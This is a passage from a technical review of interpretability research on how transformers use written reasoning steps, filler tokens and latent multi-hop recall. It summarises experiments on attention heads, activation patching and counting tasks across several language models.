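The vector no longer depends on the position i. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if their cell numbers are equal, so a query for cell 3 at position 50 matches a key for cell 3 at position 20.

The construction requires an idealised transformer in which numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text length, each head spreads its attention evenly over only the positions it selects, no position attends to itself, and the normalisation step is slightly more flexible than usual. The upper limits in the table hold with or without the last three features.

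Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assume instead that every number has a fixed count of bits, as on real hardware. A transformer that answers directly can then solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits lack majority gates. If it writes T steps first, and its embedding size grows with log n, it can compute anything that a Boolean circuit of T gates can, roughly by writing down the output of one gate at each step.

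They also trained transformers on four tasks. Three probably require sequential work: composing permutations (as in the cups example), repeated squaring, and evaluating a Boolean circuit. On these, networks of modest depth succeeded with written steps, while networks without them needed great depth or failed altogether. The fourth task, modular addition, parallelises well, and shallow networks could learn it without written steps.

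These experiments are useful because the theorems only prove that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. The theorems also concern inputs of growing size, so they don't establish whether a particular 61-layer model has enough depth for a particular question. Many questions that models get wrong need only two or three steps.

### A fact retrieved too late

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives an example of a two-hop question: which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died? Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Any large model has far more layers than the two lookups this requires, but a direct answer can still fail because the model's knowledge is stored in the weights of particular layers, and each layer runs only once per pass.

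Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 32-layer model computes 86 in layer 24, but the MLPs that turn an atomic number into an element's name are in layers 12 to 20. Those layers ran before 86 was available, and the remaining eight may not store the elements' names. If the model writes "86" first, the number is available from the first layer of the next pass, so layers 12 to 20 can look up the name.

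Biran, Gottesman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) using back-patching. They took a vector from a late layer, inserted it at an earlier layer, and let the network continue from there. This lets the middle layers process the result again, much as writing the number would, but without reducing it to a token. Brauer and colleagues report that back-patching corrected up to 66% of previously wrong answers. That figure is a maximum, but the result is still good evidence that many failures occurred because the first hop finished too late.

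Pan and colleagues describe another failure, in which Llama 2 models reliably recalled the intermediate entity but often failed to apply it to the second hop. In other cases, the models scored the intermediate entity above the answer, which for the Tesla question would mean saying 86 instead of radon. A model can also answer correctly without using the intermediate entity, because it has learned an association between the first and last entities. When researchers removed questions with such shortcuts, performance dropped by nearly a factor of three.

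*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) trained models on made-up facts to avoid shortcuts. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two made-up facts, but they could combine a made-up fact with a real one. So how a model learned a fact affects whether it can use that fact in the middle of a forward pass.

Later models do considerably better on real facts. Greenblatt built questions on which always guessing the most likely answer would score below 5%. Without written steps, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 46%, or 60% with filler, and filler raised its score on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's scores are a little uncertain because Greenblatt couldn't switch off its reasoning and instead counted any response with visible reasoning as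 wrong.

Two further results suggest that the main difficulty at this length is recalling facts from the weights early enough for the next step, rather than the number of layers. When Greenblatt put lookup tables for each hop in the prompt and repeated them along with the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all two-hop and three-hop questions and over 75% of four-hop questions correctly, so the model can chain lookups within one pass if the facts are in the text. Greenblatt also found that models were better at adding several independently recalled facts than at chaining the same number of lookups, although the difference was smaller than he had expected.

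Filler helps with hops even though they are sequential. Two or three hops fit within the network's depth if each happens early enough, and extra positions may help by letting the network look up the first fact sooner or follow several candidates at once.

### Filler tokens in trained and untrained models

Early experiments found no benefit from filler tokens. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced written reasoning with dots in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Sachan (2023) got the same result with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*.

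*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that the transformer architecture can make use of filler tokens. Small transformers trained to use filler did as well with dots as with written steps, but only on certain tasks that split into parallel parts. One such task is checking whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, since each position can test different triples and a later layer can collect the results. The models learned to use filler only if their training included written steps that could run in parallel. Ordinary text contains few examples like that, so it was reasonable to expect that large language models wouldn't learn to use filler by themselves.

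Some recent models answer more accurately when filler tokens come before the answer. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems and made them answer immediately. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots, meaningless Latin text and repeating the problem five times worked about equally well. The gain was larger on nested arithmetic, from 46.8% to 58.7%. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the first model with a measurable gain.

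The gains vary a lot between models and tasks. DeepSeek V3 went from 16.7% to 18.0% on the nested arithmetic, which could easily be noise. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, although repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%. The fall may be an artefact of responses that contained reasoning. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice tests. Smaller models tended to gain more in that paper, whereas Greenblatt found that weaker models gain little or nothing. Multiple-choice scores are sensitive to formatting, so some of those gains may have little to do with extra computation.

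*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared 13 models. Counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on products of two four-digit numbers from 71.8% to 81.8%. The largest apparent gain, 30 points for Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, is probably not real, because that model reasoned in about 90% of its outputs despite being told not to, and discarding those outputs leaves mostly the easier problems.

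If filler helps because the network works on the question at the extra positions, it should help only when it follows the question, since positions before the question can't read it. This is what happened with Opus 4.5. Repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication question added 8.9 points, compared with only 1.6 when the filler came before the question. Removing the prompt's explanation of the filler made no difference, so the model wasn't just responding to a hint to take its time.

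But in at least one case, the gain from filler can't have come from processing the question at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B multiply without worked examples, and using counting as filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The filler may have helped by changing how the answer position distributes its attention. Filler can also lower accuracy. With Qwen3.5-397B, a list of animal names reduced multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero because the model abandoned the short answer format.

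In a third task, where Qwen3-235B counted the variables in a piece of code, animal names helped a lot as filler and Fibonacci numbers only a little. Baherwani and colleagues patched the residual stream of the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, at all filler positions. Patches in layers 0 to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference, and patches from layer 70 on recovered none. They conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. This seems too strong to me, because a patch at layer 0 does little more than put the animal names back, and their own probe could not decode the answer there better than chance. The later decline is more informative, since it suggests that by layer 70 of 94 the answer position has received whatever it needs from the filler.

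### What DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 compute over dots

The most detailed study of filler is Brauer and colleagues' *Reading Between the Dots*, parts of which served earlier as an example of cache transplants. They chose four tasks with an intermediate value that they could look for:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
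| Two facts | atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The arrows run from no filler to the best filler condition. Kimi K2 solved an easier version of the equations. DeepSeek's gain on two facts was small even though filler corrected about 9% of all the examples, so filler must also have caused errors on many examples the model had got right without it. Dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains, scrambled sequences did worse, and filler before the question didn't help.

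The equations row is the most surprising, since each value depends on the previous one. The model reaches 31% accuracy without filler, so here too the chain is short enough to fit in one pass.

Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to reason, when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. The model could also produce the filler itself. Among outputs in the right format, accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

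In layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position normally gives 15.8% of its attention to the question. With filler, this drops to 3–4%, while 13–18% goes to the filler. The filler positions attend to the question and to one another. These patterns suggest that the answer position reads mostly from filler positions that have already processed the question, rather than from the question itself.

The logit lens shows what those positions contain. When DeepSeek V3 correctly added two facts over ten dots, the first fact was easiest to read in layer 50, at the "Filler:" label just before the dots. The second was easiest to read in layer 51, at a later dot, and the sum in layer 59, at the answer position. The whole calculation therefore moves up through the model's 61 layers once, as the depth limit requires, and no intermediate result returns to the first layer.

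Both facts were readable more often when the model got the sum wrong than when it got it right. But the correct sum was among the top two numbers for 2% of wrong answers, compared with 22% of right ones. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model retrieved the facts but failed to add them. That is plausible, although the correct sum is bound to be rarer near the output when the model is about to give a wrong one. With capital cities, the model sometimes failed earlier, and the city's name was harder to find.

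The researchers used their cache transplants to test whether the answer depends on these values. For one fact plus a number, they used 100 dots and 500 pairs of questions with the same number but different facts. The transplant moved the other question's answer from rank 96 to rank 11 among possible tokens. For the equations, the other question's answer moved from rank 236 to rank 15. The filler therefore contains values specific to the question, and the answer depends on them.

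The model's answer rarely depends on the transplanted values alone. After the transplant, the model switched to the other question's answer in 13% of the pairs with one fact and 6% of those with equations. In the equation pairs, the transplant changed the answer in 35% of cases, but mostly to one that was wrong for both questions. The answer position can still attend directly to the original question, and the information it gets there presumably conflicts with the transplanted values.

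A person who reads only the output sees dots, but these hidden values are fairly easy to recover with access to the network. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to collect tokens across the filler positions, without specifying in advance which values to look for. The intermediate values were among the top two candidates in 35–85% of examples, depending on the model and task. When another language model interpreted the list of tokens, the figure rose to 82–94%.

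### No filler, dots and written steps compared

The same study compares DeepSeek V3's performance on systems of equations with no filler, with 25 dots, and with written steps, using 500 examples for each. In one problem, bec is 50, cad is 2 × bec − 21, and the model must find 2 × cad − 29. The values to track are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129.

Without filler, these values all appear at the answer position, with the early ones in lower layers and the answer near the top. With dots as filler, they appear in the same order from lower to higher layers, but are spread across the filler positions. The network seems to do its usual single-pass calculation over more positions.

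With written steps, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it. By the time the model needs to double 79, that number is already in the text and available from the first layer, so the 79 doesn't have to form in a lower layer than the 158 within the same stack. The depth calculation describes this re-entry of values as input, which dots don't provide.

Brauer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is only a visual average for a single task, and they don't claim that the model uses a different algorithm in each case. They also report no accuracy for written steps, so the maps show where values form but not how much each format helps.

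Opus 4.5 solved 45% of Greenblatt's competition problems directly, 51% with filler, and 90.6% when it could write up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning. The written reasoning was much longer than the filler, but length alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Accuracy was 51.5% with filler that counted to 1,000 and 50.2% with filler that counted to 3,000, so the benefit of extra positions had already levelled off.

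On these problems, most of the improvement comes from what the model writes. Some of that improvement must come from the longer chain of computation. Some may also come from the fact that a written number is a clean input, whereas a value in the residual stream shares its vector with many others. Comparisons with filler tokens can't separate these two effects, because every written step provides both.

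## How a model finds and updates one item per written step

Many written steps require the network to find the next relevant piece of the question, combine it with the result so far, and store the new result where it can be used at later tokens. Counting is a convenient task for studying this because the same small step repeats many times and researchers know the correct running total at every point.

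### Counting records in a long text

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered sentences such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" through passages from Paul Graham's essays and asked models how many of these records each passage contained. The passages were 1,000 to 20,000 tokens long and held 1 to 20 records, with 30 passages for every combination of length and record count.

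They compared direct answers with thinking mode in twelve model groups. Ten of the groups are single models with a thinking switch. The other two, GLM and Ministral, pair a standard model with a separate reasoning model, so the weights differ too. These are some of the average accuracies:

| Model | Direct answer | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3% | 96.5% |
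| Gemma-4-E4B | 29.2% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.8% | 98.8% |
| Nemotron Nano 3-4B | 28.4% | 59.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B pair | 50.1% | 78.1% |

Thinking mode was better in every group, by 28 to 63 percentage points. Direct answers failed on large counts even when the text was short. In 1,000-token passages, their median accuracy fell from 100% with 3 records to 30% with 10 and 0% with 20.

To find out why, Shan and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B as the models processed passages of about 10,000 tokens. To get direct answers, the researchers started the reply with "Total:" so that the model had to produce the number next.

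### Broad retrieval in direct answers

When the model answers directly, some attention heads at the answer position spread their attention over many records at once. To measure this for one head, let m(j) be the attention it gives to all the tokens of record j, and let M be the sum of m(j) over the N records. The share that goes to record j is p(j) = m(j) / M. The broad retrieval score is

B = M × exp(H) / N, where H = −Σ p(j) log p(j)

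H is the entropy of the shares, and exp(H) is the effective number of records a head attends to. It equals 10 when the head divides its attention evenly among ten records and 1 when all of it goes to one. With ten records in the text, a head that spreads 60% of its attention evenly over them scores 0.6, while a head that puts the same 60% on one record scores 0.06. The top-scoring heads in both models effectively covered about 80% of the records.

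Direct answers depend on these heads. Ablating Qwen's top 32 at the answer position changed the count by an average of 54.5% of its true value, compared with 4.0% for random heads in the same layers. Ablating Gemma's top six changed it by 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random heads. These tests used passages with at most five records.

The heads collect imprecise information. By the end of each record, the residual stream contains some information about how many records have appeared so far. Shan and colleagues tested how distinct these counts are with a nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the vectors for each count and assigns a new vector to the closest average. The classifier was right 46% of the time for Qwen and 40% for Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing. The averages lie along an orderly curve, but individual vectors for different counts overlap heavily.

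A linear regression could also predict the running count fairly well from these vectors, but shifting the vectors at the last record along the regression's direction didn't reliably raise or lower the answer. This test covered only ten prompts per model, each with three records, but it is another case where a value can be predicted from the vectors and shifting them along the predictive direction doesn't reliably control the output.

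Large counts are also harder to tell apart at the answer position. Shan and colleagues divided the spread of the vectors for neighbouring counts by the distance between their averages. This ratio was about eight times as large for counts near 10 as for counts near 1. The increase seems to come mainly from the distance, which shrank to about 6% of its low-count size in Qwen and 11% in Gemma. The distance may shrink because attention computes a weighted average, and a tenth record changes an average of nine much less than a second record changes an average of one. Shan and colleagues conjecture instead that broad retrieval accumulates noise as records are added, but the spread fell by a third in Qwen and rose by only a quarter in Gemma.

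### Targeted retrieval in thinking mode

In thinking mode the models usually list the records one by one, and certain heads turn to the next record just before the model writes it down. The targeted retrieval score of a head at step k is the share of its attention that goes to the right record:

T = Σ a(q, s), summed over all tokens s of record k

Here q is the position just before the model writes item k, and a(q, s) is the attention weight from q to s. The researchers average T over all the steps they can identify in a trace. In one example, 92%, 89% and 90% of a Qwen head's attention to records went to the matching record just before the model wrote the third, fourth and fifth items. A step like this needs only one record, so it doesn't matter that a blend of ten would be hard to decode.

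The running count is also easier to read from the written list than from the passage. In the first comparison Shan and colleagues report, the classifier identified an item's place in the list 98% of the time, against 46% for records in the passage during direct runs. They used 30 Qwen inputs with ten records each, selected because the model's list was correct, complete and numbered in order. However, a vector at the end of "7. Seoul – 86" may represent a 7 only because attention copied it from a few tokens earlier, and the two figures come from different layers.

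Without that selection, the classifier's accuracy on written items was 58.9% for Qwen and 71.8% for Gemma. Both are still higher than the 46% and 40% for direct answers, but Qwen's advantage is much smaller than in the headline result.

In thinking mode, the count at the answer position also depends less on the subject matter. Shan and colleagues trained classifiers on passages about cities and tested them on the same task with flowers. When the models answered directly, accuracy dropped by 17 points in Qwen and 15 in Gemma. In thinking mode, it dropped by 2 points in Qwen and not at all in Gemma.

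### Which states affect the next item or the total

The thinking-mode interventions changed different things and measured different outcomes:

| Change | Effect on the next record | Effect on the final count |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the top targeted heads | Failures rise by 60 points (Qwen) and 80 (Gemma) | Failures rise by 100 points in both |
| Ablate random heads in the same layers | Failures rise by 10 and 7 points | Failures rise by 37 and 57 points |
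| Copy the vectors of a later written item into an earlier one | The model skips a record in 24 of 30 trials (Qwen) and 21 of 30 (Gemma) | Not measured |
| Blank the passage's records once the list is complete | Not applicable | Accuracy stays at 97% and 70% |
| Blank the written reasoning | Not applicable | Accuracy falls from 97% to 1% and from 70% to 15% |

Ablating the targeted heads shows that the next lookup depends on them, though the test covered only ten transitions per model. Gemma relies heavily on one head in layer 30, and removing it alone left one correct lookup in ten. Qwen is more robust. With 64 heads removed, it still found the next record at least nine times out of ten, but with 128 removed, it found it only four times. After a small ablation, some of Qwen's remaining heads attended more strongly to the next record. This looks like self-repair, but Shan and colleagues didn't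 test whether it preserved the lookup.

The effect of the heads on the total is less clear. The ablation stayed in place for every later token, so a wrong total could come from a failed later lookup or from damage to something else the heads do. Ablating random heads also had a large effect, which adds to the uncertainty.

Replacing the vectors of written items gives the most direct evidence about how the model keeps its place. The researchers used lists without item numbers, so that the model couldn't continue by reading the last number. Suppose the model has just written the fifth item. They replace that item's vectors, in one middle layer, with those from the sixth item of a run that is one step ahead. When this works, the model writes the seventh item next, even though the last one in the text is the fifth. In nearly every successful trial, it then went on to the eighth without another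 replacement. When the researchers instead reinserted an item's own vectors, the model almost never skipped an item.

The patch also works in the other direction. Replacing the seventh item's vectors with the sixth's made Qwen write the seventh record again in 29 of 30 trials and Gemma in 22 of 30. Gemma usually continued normally afterwards, but Qwen did so in only 5 of the 29 cases, possibly because repeating a record makes it start checking its list.

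The next lookup therefore depends on the vectors stored at the latest item, even when they conflict with the visible text. Shan and colleagues call these vectors counter states. But the patch covers the whole item, so it also transfers information about the city and its score. The model could be using this information to find the record after Seoul, without representing that it has found six. Patching only the item's last token, or its last four, worked less well than patching the whole item.

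The final total could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model skips one of ten records. If its counter jumped ahead, the total it writes should still be ten, but if it only keeps its place in the list and counts the written items at the end, the total should be nine. The researchers stopped generation after 96 tokens, which ended every Qwen trial early, and they report only which records came next.

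Blanking shows that once the list exists, the model can produce the total without the original records but needs the vectors at its own written reasoning. Those vectors contain both the listed items and any running count, so this result doesn't show which of the two the total comes from either. Shan and colleagues also swapped the final-layer vector at the answer position between problems. The answer usually changed with it, but a patch that late reveals little about how the model arrived at the count.

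This mechanism doesn't require a thinking mode. When the researchers switched thinking off and told the models to list the records as unnumbered bullets, the same kind of patch made Qwen skip a record in 25 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21. Blanking the passage did lower accuracy here, from 100% to 91% in Qwen and from 79% to 62% in Gemma, so some of these answers still drew on the original records.

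Shan and colleagues also trained two small transformers from scratch to count three target characters in shuffled Shakespeare. The one that listed each match before answering developed targeted heads and reached 95% accuracy. The one that answered directly developed broad heads and reached 21%. Yet at the listing model's written items, the classifier identified the running count only 15–34% of the time, depending on the layer. A model can apparently count well without a clean counter at every step, which fits the bookmark explanation at least as well.

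### Why long lists still fail

Looking up records one at a time has its own weakness, because a single missed or repeated record usually makes the total wrong. Suppose each lookup fails with probability γ, and failures are independent. The chance that all N lookups succeed is the product of N factors of 1 − γ:

p(correct) = (1 − γ)^N ≈ 1 − Nγ when Nγ is small

With γ at 1%, a model would count 10 records correctly 90% of the time, 20 records 82% of the time and 100 records only 37% of the time. Longer passages appear to raise γ, and the effect compounds with each record. Raising γ from 1% to 3% lowers accuracy by 2 points with one record and by 27 points with twenty.

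Shan and colleagues added a constant failure rate to this formula and fitted it to the median accuracies in thinking mode. For counts left out of the fit, the typical error was 3.6 points. This is a good match, but they estimated γ from final answers and never measured how often a lookup failed. Errors can also cancel, as when a model skips one record and lists another twice.

The formula doesn't extrapolate well to longer texts. When it was fitted to passages of up to 20,000 tokens, its predictions of Qwen3-32B's accuracy at 25,000 to 100,000 tokens were typically off by 44 points. Some of the model's errors at these lengths are unrelated to the number of records. In 100,000-token passages with a single record, the model was correct in 14 of 30 cases in thinking mode and in 22 when it answered directly. Twelve of the thinking outputs reached the 4,096-token limit, most while repeating phrases.

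### Even influence with uneven attention

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) measured how much each item influences the answer. Their models saw one letter per turn of a conversation and then had to say which of two target letters had appeared more often. The main condition used 40 letters, split roughly 22 to 18 between the targets. Given the same conversation, the models either answered directly after the last letter or reasoned first.

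The measure is an integration kernel, which psychologists use to study how people weigh evidence over time. Call the target letters A and B. Let x(i) be +1 if letter i is A, −1 if it is B and 0 otherwise, and let y be the model's score for answering A minus its score for answering B. A regression over many sequences then estimates

y = b + Σ w(i) · x(i) + error

where b is a constant and the weight w(i) is the influence of the letter at position i. A model that counts correctly gives every position the same weight, because each A adds one to the tally wherever it appears.

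In direct answers, averaged over seven models, the last few letters had by far the most weight, the first letter had a little, and the middle letters had almost none. The models did little better than guessing. After reasoning, the weights were nearly equal and the answers were better.

In the four models where Xue and colleagues recorded attention, the heads that respond to the letters still concentrated their attention from the answer position on the first and last letters, much as in direct answers.

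These results are compatible because the kernel covers the whole computation from the letters to the answer, while attention at the answer position covers only the last stage. Suppose the 17th letter is an A. As the model recounts, it attends to that letter and raises the written tally from 8 to 9. The answer position then reads the tally. The 17th letter therefore influences the answer even if the answer position never attends to it, and it has as much influence as any other A because each A adds one to the tally. The attention curves are also scaled so that the letters' shares add up to 1, so they would look just as uneven if the answer position gave the letters almost no attention.

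Xue and colleagues show several reasoning traces that follow this pattern. Attention moves through the letters in order while the model counts, and the answer position attends partly to the written counts. But they chose these traces as illustrations and changed nothing inside the models, so they can't rule out that the direct runs already contained a running count and that reasoning only helped the model use it. This seems to happen in some counting tasks. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) report that later components fail to pass on a correct count or suppress it. The blanking experiment by Shan and colleagues, on a different task, is stronger evidence that an answer can rely on the written list alone.

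The amount of reasoning is also consistent with a recount. In all seven models, it grew markedly with the number of letters and depended much less on how close the two tallies were. Practice didn't remove the need for reasoning. When the models played ten games in a row with feedback but no reasoning, their answers became more confident and less accurate, and the last letter influenced them even more.

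### Several items in one step

A written step can also cover a group of items, provided the network can count the group in a single pass. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, gave models lists such as "apple, apple, apple" and divided some of them with vertical bars into groups of six to nine. They then asked for the total, either immediately or after a written count for each group. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy depended on the length of the list:

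| Input and output | 11–20 items | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list, direct answer | 38% | 13% | 6% | 0% |
| Plain list, "step by step" prompt | 45% | 11% | 3% | 0% |
| Groups, direct answer | 20% | 13% | 5% | 1% |
| Groups, written group counts | 95% | 61% | 38% | 24% |

The plain-list prompt told the model to count step by step but didn't ask it to list the items, so its poor results don't contradict the gains from listing records.

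The researchers read the counts inside the network using CountScope, a method from *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2026). CountScope copies one token's vector into an otherwise empty counting prompt and records which number the model produces. In Qwen2.5-7B, the count rose within each group and restarted after each bar, so the tokens at the end of a group held that group's count.

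This explains why the bars alone don't help. No position in the list holds the total, so a direct answer has to collect several group counts and add them in the same pass. For lists of 11 to 30 items, 43.6% of Llama3-8B's wrong direct answers equaled the size of the largest group. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 13%, so that model must usually fail in some other way.

Hasani and colleagues blocked attention to find which heads move the counts when the model writes out its steps. Head 13 in layer 22 mattered most for bringing a group's count to the step that reports it, and head 1 in the same layer for bringing the reported counts to the total. Fewer heads had an effect when blocked than the attention patterns had suggested, perhaps because other heads can partly compensate.

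The researchers also swapped vectors between two problems. In one, the model had written group counts of 7, 4 and 8, totaling 19. In the other, it had written 5, 6 and 3, totaling 14. They swapped the vectors at the colon, space and number tokens of the second step, in layers 18 to 24. The model's totals changed to 21 and 12, the correct sums if the 4 and the 6 trade places. The text still showed the old numbers, so here too the model used the stored vectors rather than the visible tokens.

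Most remaining errors came from the group counts. Qwen2.5-7B got 53% of these counts right and added the written counts correctly 86% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 89% and 100%. Adding groups creates more chances for error, as adding records does.

Written group counts aren't always necessary, though. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, answered 75% of the longest grouped lists correctly without them and 52% with them. It may have learned in training to add group counts within a single pass.

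### Lookup and update in other tasks

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues had described a simple version of this mechanism two years earlier. *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers that process a sequence x(1), x(2), … by writing down a state after each element:

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), x(t))

For parity, the state is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. Given the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the model should write 1, 1, 0, 1.

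Two layers are enough to do this. Suppose the model has written the first two states and needs the third. The four inputs occupy positions 1 to 4, an end-of-input mark is at position 5, and the latest state is at position 7. A head in the first layer finds the mark and copies the mark's position. The first MLP computes the position of the next input, 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, and a head in the second layer fetches that input, which is 1. The second MLP combines it with the latest state, also 1, and outputs the third state, 0. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head.

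Trained models developed the predicted attention patterns, which hardly changed with the input values. The lookup was also reusable. After training a model only to copy its input, the researchers retrained just the second MLP on parity, and the model reached 100% accuracy. Lookup is harder in real text, where the next record may be thousands of tokens away at no predictable distance and a model can't find it by subtracting positions alone.

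Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied this update more closely in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*. They trained GPT-2-style models on several problems based on finite automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. One problem, called A5, uses 60 rearrangements of five objects and resembles tracking shuffled cups. At each step, the model writes the arrangement reached so far.

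Activation patching pointed to the MLPs, mainly the first MLP at the position of the next input and the late MLPs at the position where the model predicts the new state. The last layer's MLP accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's logit. Zhang and colleagues then measured how much the active neurons overlapped between problems, dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. The overlap was close to 1 when two problems led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different states, giving a combined score of 0.991 out of 1. The model therefore represents a state in much the same way whichever problem led to it, as an automaton would.

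The update also uses the written state. When the researchers falsified the latest state, accuracy on the next one fell to 0.017, about 1 in 60. This is roughly the result to expect if the model applies the rule faithfully, since a wrong state leads to a wrong successor. Falsifying only earlier states had almost no effect. A model trained on sequences of up to 20 inputs fell from 99% accuracy at length 20 to 53% at 23 and 0% at 30, whereas a true automaton would handle any length. The rule is the same at every step, so the model probably has trouble finding the right input in longer sequences.

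In all of these tasks the order of the items is fixed, whereas in deduction the model has to choose which fact and rule to use next. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) gave five models sets of facts and rules, with worked examples showing how to apply one rule per step. In a typical step, the model selects the known fact A, applies a rule that A implies D, and adds D to the known facts.

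The models were least certain when choosing a fact, deciding whether the step needed another fact, and choosing a rule, and were usually confident when writing what followed. For each decision, Nguyen and colleagues patched about 3% of the attention heads at the position just before the choice. This restored nearly all of the lost logit difference for choosing facts and rules, and about 60–85% for deciding whether to add another fact.

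The heads that read the facts and rules from the question are in earlier layers. Patching the strongest of them generally had less effect, probably because other heads carry the same information.

Ablating about 3% of all heads, chosen from those that read information or make the decisions, cut the share of correct steps from roughly 65% in Qwen3-8B and 50% in Llama-3.1-8B to nearly zero. The models still wrote steps in the right format, but with the wrong facts and rules. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers did far less damage. Scores on a general-knowledge test also fell when the chosen heads were ablated, so these heads aren't used only for deduction. Setting their outputs to zero may itself disrupt the network. The experiments also leave out the MLPs, which did most of the updating in the automaton models.

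## How the answer reads the finished reasoning

Once a model has written "17 × 6 = 102, 102 + 5 =", the answer position attends to the cached keys and values of those steps. These reflect the written tokens but can also hold information that the network gathered or computed at those positions. The answer may therefore depend on the written tokens alone, or on information in the cache that the tokens don't express.

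The reasoning text doesn't always determine the answer by itself. Hasani and colleagues changed a model's total by swapping stored vectors while leaving the text unchanged, and in *MEMENTO* a model did worse with identical summaries when their cache was recomputed. Neither experiment shows how much a model relies on information stored outside the text in an ordinary trace, since a model that has just written "102 + 5" could get everything it needs from the two numbers.

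### Reasoning without words

When a model reasons in continuous vectors instead of tokens, it produces no reasoning text for the answer position to use. At that position, the model must either retrieve the result from activations cached during reasoning or recompute it from the question.

In the cache transplants by Ding and colleagues, the result depended much more on the values than on the keys. That is plausible if a given reasoning position plays the same role in both problems, because the transplanted keys would then direct attention to the same places as the original keys.

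The model that failed the test for necessity may have had another way to reach the answer, perhaps directly from the question, which stays in the cache throughout.

The position of a vector also matters, since Liang and Pan could repair a wrong answer only by patching early reasoning positions. A vector seems to affect the answer when the information it holds isn't available elsewhere, and a value that is easy to read may be stored in several places.

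These are small models trained for the purpose. A model that reasons in text can get the result more easily from the number it has written.

### Attention from the answer to the reasoning

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, tracked attention in three reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek distilled these models from its much larger reasoning model, R1, by training Llama and Qwen models on R1's outputs. They write their reasoning between two markers and then give a separate answer, which for a mathematics problem often includes a worked solution.

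The reasoning improved these answers. When the researchers replaced it with a statement that the model had finished thinking, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell by about 10 percentage points. For R1 itself, the difference was about 5 points. However, the prompt still told the models to reason step by step, so without a reasoning section they probably wrote steps in the answer instead. The gap between reasoning and answering directly could be much larger.

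Averaged over all heads and layers, the answer tokens attended substantially to the reasoning, though less than to earlier parts of the answer. They attended relatively little to the question, perhaps because it was short and far away, and hardly at all to the markers, so the models don't seem to collect a summary of the reasoning at the closing marker.

A head that spreads its attention evenly still gives a long passage a large share of it. One head in the first layer of the Llama-based model scored highly for this reason, with nearly uniform attention to tokens such as punctuation and prepositions. But most of the ten highest-scoring heads in each model were in the middle layers (8–16 in the Llama-based model, 14–22 and 12–20 in the two Qwen-based ones). They overlapped little with the strongest induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed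 it, or with the strongest retrieval heads, which copy facts out of long texts.

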